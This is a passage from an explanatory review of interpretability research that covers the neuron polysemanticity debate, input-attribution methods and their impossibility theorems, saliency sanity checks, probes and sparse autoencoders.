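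The retraining is the stronger evidence, because it removes the supposed symptom without giving the network any more room. But it does so in only one image classifier, which has far fewer things to represent than a language model. Evidence from language models is less favourable to Cammarata. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that polysemantic structure transfers between language models with different architectures and training, which would be surprising if each network packed its features at random. They still attribute the structure to superposition, though, and describe the associations behind it as stable but not fully intelligible, so a combination can recur across models for a reason and still not make sense to a person.

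### What the 90% counts

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's value in this model is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the audits treat each sign, called a pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

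The auditor has to decide how weak a response to count. A neuron that responds most strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to voyages and steam engines. If weak responses count, most neurons have more offshoots. Tools can also make a neuron appear to have more functions than it does. One tool analyzed only the preceding text, so it reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. For strong responses in the sets he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but he notes that those samples were small. He does not want a single standard for all neurons and asks readers to treat any overall score as a rough guide.

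The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 1.7% covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a neuron passed only if a written description let GPT-4 predict its values well. The 90% figure comes from a different and much more recent model. It counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative can count as two successes. A pole passes if its strong responses have one main job, even if no one can predict its exact values.

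The Hindustan Times reports a figure for the same model, GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Most of the rise from 1.7% therefore occurs within the same network. It must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, but the two percentages alone can't show which.

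Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A passage of the essay that thezvi quotes gives his objection some support. When a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata would treat them as one group because they are similar for the network's purposes, even if people see no likeness. That may be correct as a theory of how neurons form, but as a counting rule it makes some of the disputed neurons single-meaning by definition.

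### Tests that do not depend on a count

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It examines what a neuron does in the computation of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and mostly avoids the question of what counts as one concept. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper develops his case and is not an independent check on it.

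The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (the experts). For each token, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore depends mostly on strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

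AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom about the neuron's topic and a vague description would often be enough. In a harder test, the team disabled a neuron and substituted activations guessed from its description. In the range of strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired at best. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult to explain if the descriptions are mere rationalisations.

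Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. In the MLP formula, each neuron's value multiplies one fixed list of numbers, so a neuron always pushes the stream along the same line, forwards or backwards. That push could still combine unrelated concepts, but they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

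One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. It promotes the token "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron responds to both computer security and the New Testament, but its effect on the output is the same in each case. It therefore gives a good explanation of why the model wrote "John", but using it to detect questions about the Bible would produce false alarms.

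This suggests that neurons might be adequate for some purposes and poor for others, and practical results so far are similarly mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were better than keyword search for spotting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

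Even a network of perfectly readable neurons might be too large to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026; anonymous) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for a token.

In all four families of ordinary models, those without experts, the share of neurons needed for one token fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger Gemma models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose less in the other families, about sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. inneratom-ai report that the share in Goodfire's own model is about 18%, not 7.8%, once one counts an expert that processes every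 token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

These numbers do not contradict the 90% estimate, since a neuron can be both necessary and readable, and inneratom-ai have announced a separate study of the labels. The numbers do affect how useful readable neurons are. Even if all 286,000 contributions to one word were named correctly, the list would be closer to a complete record of the arithmetic than to the account of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Cammarata expects the large number of neurons to help, because each neuron that researchers understand constrains the interpretation of its neighbours, and he would have AI agents do much of the work. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole language model.

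Nanda doubts that understanding the parts would guarantee a complete picture. His example in the Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Someone could label both neurons accurately and still have no idea what they do together. Goodfire's circuit tracing partly addresses this by looking for the combinations in which a neuron matters, but it can find only those that occur in the text being studied.

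The choice of text limits the other results too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that this research was partly meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including some unlike anything in the training data. Average loss over ordinary text is weak evidence about such situations. Switching off weak activations raised the loss by 2.9% on average, but those activations might be essential on a rare input, and a neuron with one function in ordinary text might have another on such an input.

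Networks also keep information outside their neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model close to full capacity probably avoids superposition in its neurons, because interference would make the computation too noisy. Linsefors expects such a model to use something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs the compression more. This is plausible because GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,600 numbers for each token, and every layer has to pass information through them. So Cammarata could be right about neurons and Elhage and colleagues about the residual stream.

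### What this means for planning

If Cammarata is right, Guide Labs' premise is false. Training for prediction alone would have produced readable units, which researchers could study without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Guide Labs could still make its argument about guarantees, and Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1 strengthens it. Changing the architecture, while keeping the data and model size the same, made the last layer go from almost unreadable to almost entirely readable. The engineers who devised those changes wanted better learning and got readable neurons by accident. Unless somebody checks, a later improvement could make the neurons unreadable again, so there is reason to consider readability when choosing an architecture. This is a much milder form of planning than labelling the training data or adding terms to the loss.

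If he is wrong and superposition is common in neurons, reading them one by one will mislead, and post-hoc methods need different units. Explanation would then be harder but still possible. In the triangular example, anyone who knows the three directions can read a single active feature exactly, and can still identify a pair because the absent feature reads −1. The information is lost only when all three are active, and then it is unavailable to the network too. The practical difficulty is finding the directions, since the network's designers didn't choose them.

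The claim that no method can explain such a network would be true only if the network had units and directions that mix their inputs in ways no usable description fits, which is a worse problem than superposition. Some of the 2 to 4% of poles that Cammarata has not understood may be like this, but failing to find a description does not show that none exists.

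## Do scores for parts of the input show what a model relied on?

Attribution methods score words or pixels, which people can already read, so they don't have to search for readable units inside a network. But a word or pixel can "contribute" to an output in several senses, and the main methods use different ones.

### Three ways to score an input

Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. If $F$ is the model's score for one output, the saliency of input $x_i$ is $\partial F / \partial x_i$. For an image, the pixels' saliency values form a picture called a saliency map.

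The gradient can be zero for an input that affected the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 and would have been 0 if $x$ had been 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

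$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with 0 as the reference input, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Integrated gradients always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Start with every input missing, add the inputs one at a time, and note how much the output changes when input $i$ arrives. The score of $i$ is the average change over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, and there are $M$ inputs in all,

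$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

These scores are complete too. $M$ inputs form $2^M$ sets, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample of them. Most networks also can't leave an input out, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other examples, usually training data, and averages the resulting outputs.

### Two words that would each have been enough

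Suppose a spam filter looks for two suspicious words. Each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 otherwise, and the filter's output is the larger of the two, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. If a message contains both words, the output is 1. Deleting either word leaves the output at 1, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives both a score of 0.

Shapley scores can be computed with the reference input (0,0), a message with neither word. If the first word is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the other order, the second word produces the whole increase. Each word's score is its average over the two orders, 0.5. With the reference input (1,0), a message that already contains the first word, the output stays at 1, so both scores are 0.

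All of these calculations are correct. The deletion scores are zero because neither word was necessary on its own. The scores of 0.5 split the credit for the difference in output between this message and one with neither word, and the last two scores are zero because there is no difference to split. Neither pair of zeros means that the filter ignores these words, since deleting both brings the output down to 0. The user has to decide which comparison matters.

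Two methods can give different scores even when they use the same reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with input (1,3) and reference input (0,0). Integrated gradients give the whole score of 1 to the first input, because it limits the output all along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,3). Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output rises only after both inputs have changed from their reference values, whichever changes first. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

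Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable. After other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is unique, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gave four sets of conditions that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Each result shows what follows from a particular list of conditions. Since the two methods can give different scores, neither result shows that its method's scores are the correct measure of what a model relied on.

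For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the reference input. But the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the reference, so a black pixel always gets a score of 0, even in a network that recognises penguins by their black backs.

The problem with the two suspicious words also arises in language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes removing the source sentences that supposedly led a model to write something. There was a limit to how much this changed the text, whichever method had picked the sentences. A model can write something plausible from memory, so the sentence in the prompt and the model's memory may each be enough to produce the text.

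### Maps that survive the loss of the model

Even when researchers agree on the question, a method might compute something that has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone. In a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, so its maps should also have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

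Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, since randomising the model's weights changed their maps. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer that still retains information about where things are in the image. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient. Randomising the weights made no visible difference to the maps from either failed method, which resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

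With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores changed, and their rank correlation with the original scores, counting signs, fell to about zero. The outline survived because the formula multiplies by the input, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird. A person looking at the map might therefore take it for a good explanation of a network that can no longer recognize birds.

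These results are from 2018 and concern image classifiers, and later checks have given mixed results for individual methods. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the same control to Aurora, a large weather model. Full randomisation turned the maps from integrated gradients into nearly constant fields, so the method clearly passed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an older image classifier. The maps from one new method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a measure of visual similarity fell to about 0.5.

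Whether a map appears to change after randomisation can depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after randomisation, but its top tenth of patches had only a 10.9% overlap with the original's, close to the 10% expected by chance. Passing the test is also a low standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can depend on the learned weights and still be of no use for the task at hand.

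### Faults that nobody suspects

Finding a shortcut in a model is a more practical test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built shortcuts into image classifiers by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class. Models for which fewer than 10% switched served as the comparison.

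When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged pictures, the faulty models' maps highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. The same methods also raised false alarms on pictures of dogs, where maps from models that ignored the tag scored 0.73 to 0.81, about the same as the 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on it. No method reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

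Someone who does not know about the tag may have only untagged pictures to check. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on such pictures and concluded that the methods would not reveal the fault. For most methods, the two models' maps did differ, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4. But a hospital usually has no sound copy of its model to compare against, and a map of an untagged picture cannot highlight a tag.

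They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend various models. For faulty models, people who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw maps. For sound models, the median was 4 in both cases. The maps made people somewhat more cautious about faulty models, but not enough to reject them. Warning people who saw maps did not lower their median rating below 3. The only group to reject the faulty models had been warned and used a different kind of tool, which tests whether a model depends on a concept that the user names.

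This result bears on Rudin's remark that even an explainable model would have revealed that a network was using the word "portable" on chest X-rays. Maps can confirm such a fault once somebody suspects it, but they are much less reliable for finding one that nobody suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares methods differently and disputes this general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal shortcuts unknown to the user.

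### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

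Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The team also showed explainability practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

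Some of this disagreement is harmless. Take the linear model $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ with the input (1, 10) and the reference input (0, 0). The gradients are 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks higher. The integrated gradients are 3 and 10, so $x_2$ ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, because gradients measure the effect of a small change in each variable, while integrated gradients measure how much each variable contributes to the difference in output from the reference input. This fits Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data, where integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input and disagreed strongly with plain gradients.

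Disagreement between explanation methods is still a risk, because a loan officer who sees two rankings may not know that they answer different questions, and some methods may be wrong about the network. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* cites the disagreement as a reason to design interpretable networks. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the milder proposal of training models so that the explanation methods agree more. Agreement would not establish that the explanations are faithful, though, since two methods can make the same mistake.

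### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed by up to $\delta$. They have two possibilities in mind, $g_0$ and $g_1$, for example that the output rises with the input and that it falls. They see only the scores and use some rule to choose between the possibilities. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right in the worst case where $g_0$ is true, and sensitivity the same for $g_1$. Then

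$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule based on these scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof assumes that the input can vary beyond the range of $\delta$ and that the reference input (or some of the reference inputs, if there are several) lies outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains any model that behaves like $g_0$ or $g_1$ within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy this last assumption.

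An example with one input shows why the result holds. Let the reference input be 0 and the actual input 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls by 0.1 for every further 0.1, so it also outputs 1 at $x = 1$. Any complete method must give the input a score of $1 - 0 = 1$ in both models. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1, so it cannot show whether the slope at 1 is positive or negative.

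This means we can't read a positive score as "more of this would raise the output", or a score of zero as "changing this makes no difference", unless we know more about the model. The scores may still correctly answer the question they were defined to answer, which is how to divide the difference from the reference input. The result also doesn't cover plain gradients, which distinguish A from B and which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

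The theorem is also about the worst case, and networks that arise from real training might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five datasets of tables and three of images, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at telling whether an increase in an input would raise the output and at telling whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. (The image tests concerned single pixels, which is a severe standard, since one pixel seldom matters much.)

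Later theorems show that the difficulty arises when inputs carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two columns of a table are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that uses the first, and another may produce an equally accurate model that uses the second. A faithful ranking then has to change when developers retrain the model, which is the inconvenience Guide Labs pointed out.

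*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when inputs are correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, while scores for groups of inputs can succeed. In the spam filter, the two words have a score of 1 as a group, which equals the effect of removing both.

### Precise questions and missing words

Someone defending input scores does best to accept most of this evidence. People who know exactly which change they care about can often make it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such direct queries work if the output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs in question, so this method is suited to testing a particular suspicion,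 not surveying a whole image.

Testing how a model's output changes when part of the input is missing also requires a model trained on inputs with missing parts. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that Shapley scores would be worse without such training, because they require outputs for strange mixtures of the input and the reference input. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs say that gradients fail their condition of agreement, because the slope at a point does not predict the effect of a larger change, and that deletion fails their condition of validity. Their method includes training with masked words, which fixes the problem with deletion, but a user who suspects two words still has to decide whether to mask one or both.

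Most studies of language models test attribution by deletion without this preparation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scores the tokens in prompts for models such as Llama and Qwen, replaces the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Zero is itself a reference input, which may never have appeared in an ordinary language model's training.

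Deletion tests can also favour the wrong method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that some methods do well in these tests simply because their scores leave more of the text in place. It therefore rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. Even then, the methods identify different kinds of evidence. Some find a few words that are enough for the model to give its answer, while others find a broad set of words whose removal stops the model from giving it.

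Language models pose a further difficulty because, unlike image classifiers, they write many words before reaching an answer. A number in the prompt may affect an intermediate step, which then affects the answer, and a method that links the prompt directly to the answer can miss this. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence through the generated text. Its method did better than the direct one in all 40 comparisons on questions that need several steps or facts, by 11% on average, and its average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. Methods were again scored on how well they predicted the effect of altering the prompt, so these gains leave open whether the altered prompts were fair tests.

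*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests a narrower question. A language model receives a piece of outside information that points to a particular answer, and it has to state whether it relied on that information. The researchers compare the statement with the information's measured influence on the answer, and count omissions separately from false claims of reliance. This question has a definite answer, but the design largely avoids cases like the spam filter, in which two pieces of information point the same way and either would have been enough. Most of the experiments supply only one piece, and the others supply pieces that conflict.

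## Do probes and sparse autoencoders find the variables a model computes with?

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for the properties that a network represents in its activations. To use a probe, they choose a property and test whether they can read it from the activations. A sparse autoencoder produces a large set of directions, and people have to work out afterwards what each one represents. With either method, finding a property in the activations is not enough to show that the network computes with it.

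### What an accurate probe shows

To train a probe, researchers run a network on labelled examples, record its activations at one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts the labels from those activations. If the probe predicts parts of speech, each word's label is a tag such as noun or verb. A linear probe multiplies the word's activations by a table of learned weights to get a score for each tag, then picks the tag with the highest score. A more powerful probe, such as a small MLP, has a hidden layer.

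A probe may be accurate only because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. These tags follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

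They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on grammar and 21.6 on memorisation, so selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, fell from 26.0 to 4.5. With only 10 hidden units, the probe still got 97.2% of the real tags right, but its accuracy on the random ones fell to 80.6%.

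Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that a probe can use it as a shortcut to the tag. If so, the higher accuracy does not mean that the first layer represents grammar better.

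Other researchers doubt that control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. A probe's ability to memorise therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, which removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

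These refinements all concern whether the information is present. Suppose a layer has only two activations, $a$ and $b$. The next layer uses only $a$, but $b$ records whether the sentence is in the past tense. A linear probe would read the tense perfectly and might have excellent selectivity, yet setting $b$ to zero would not change the output. Only an intervention along the probe's direction can show whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

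### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels, using activations recorded from a finished model whose weights stay fixed. The autoencoder's hidden units are often called features, which implies that they match properties the model represents. "Latents" is the more neutral term.

For an activation $x$, the autoencoder first computes a value for every latent,

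$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i),$$

where $e_i$ is a list of learned weights and $c_i$ a learned constant. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most latents can be inactive. Each latent also has a learned direction $d_i$. The autoencoder adds up the directions of the active latents, in proportion to their values, to reconstruct the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

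There are usually many more latents than dimensions, to allow for superposition. In a common version, training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The squared distance penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The activity term includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the values small and the directions long.

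Suppose that $x = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder can reconstruct $x$ exactly as 3 times $(1,0)$ plus 4 times $(0,1)$, with a penalty of $7\lambda$, or as 5 times $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. The single direction gives the lower loss, even if the network computed the 3 and the 4 separately and will use them for different purposes, because the loss does not depend on those later uses. The method therefore relies on the sparsest description also being the one the network uses.

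Some later designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU learns the threshold at which a latent becomes active.

### Latents that change what the model writes

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) after trying to train models with interpretable neurons. Only one neuron in those models could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several things.

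They explain why using an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts that word with certainty and assigns equal probability to the other three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always assigns equal probability to two words, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Minimizing prediction loss therefore favors the neuron with two meanings.

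Bricken and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. One latent was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. That share was 98% when the latent's activation was high and 25% when it was lowest. No neuron matched this latent, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

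An autoencoder could find such a pattern in the text even if the model didn't use it. The autoencoder had no information about what the model did with the activations, so the effects on the output are a separate test. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that followed. In another experiment, they held a latent at its highest observed value while the model wrote, and the text matched their interpretation of the latent.

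The researchers chose the Arabic latent partly because it was easy to test. To judge more typical cases, one of them rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median rating for latents was 12 out of 14, and Cammarata later recalled that the median for neurons was 0. Claude also had to identify the output tokens that each latent or neuron made more likely, given a description of what activated it. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provided. A much larger dictionary of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

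*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and fewer than 300 in each were active on an average token. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the dictionary's training data contained no pictures. Fixing this latent at ten times its normal maximum made Claude begin to identify itself as the bridge.

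Another latent was active on errors in computer code, such as a misspelled variable name, a division by zero and invalid inputs, in several programming languages, but not on misspellings in English prose. Raising its activation on correct code made Claude output a false error message. Lowering it on faulty code made Claude predict the result the code would have produced without the fault.

These experiments show that the directions can control behaviour in ways that fit their labels. The experiments are weaker evidence about how the model usually computes, because an activation at ten times its maximum is far outside the normal range. Guide Labs' condition of validity would exclude such a test.

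Switching a latent off on an ordinary prompt is more informative. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The preference fell most when they switched off a latent related to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles or the Lakers. The California latent was only the 97th most active on the prompt, so its activity was a poor guide to its importance. Switching it off had little effect on a prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, as we would expect if Claude used it to find the state. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

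For a few concepts, they also compared latents with simple probe directions, which they computed by subtracting the activations on unrelated examples from those on relevant ones. They could not interpret the probe directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases could not use them to steer Claude as intended. They computed each probe from only a handful of examples, so these results are weak evidence about probes trained on large datasets.

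The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have a latent. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion active latents. They think that finding all the features in every layer would take more computing power than training Claude did, unless the methods improve. They also could not check a dictionary as a whole, because nobody knows which features Claude has.

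### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided that problem by making artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones, neither of which is known for a real network.

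The experiment compared each true direction with the closest learned one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, where 100% means perfect reconstruction and 0% means doing no better than always predicting the average. Yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which uses a hierarchical dictionary, did about as badly. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations must have contained enough information to identify them.

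In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Reconstructing common features lowers the loss most, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. Similarly, rare concepts in Claude tended to have no latent.

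The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike those of real text, though Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. The poor results still show that good reconstruction is not evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the features. The good result for TopK may not carry over to language models. On real activations, partly random versions of TopK performed nearly as well as the trained one, and the same was true of the other designs.

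### Autoencoders with random parts

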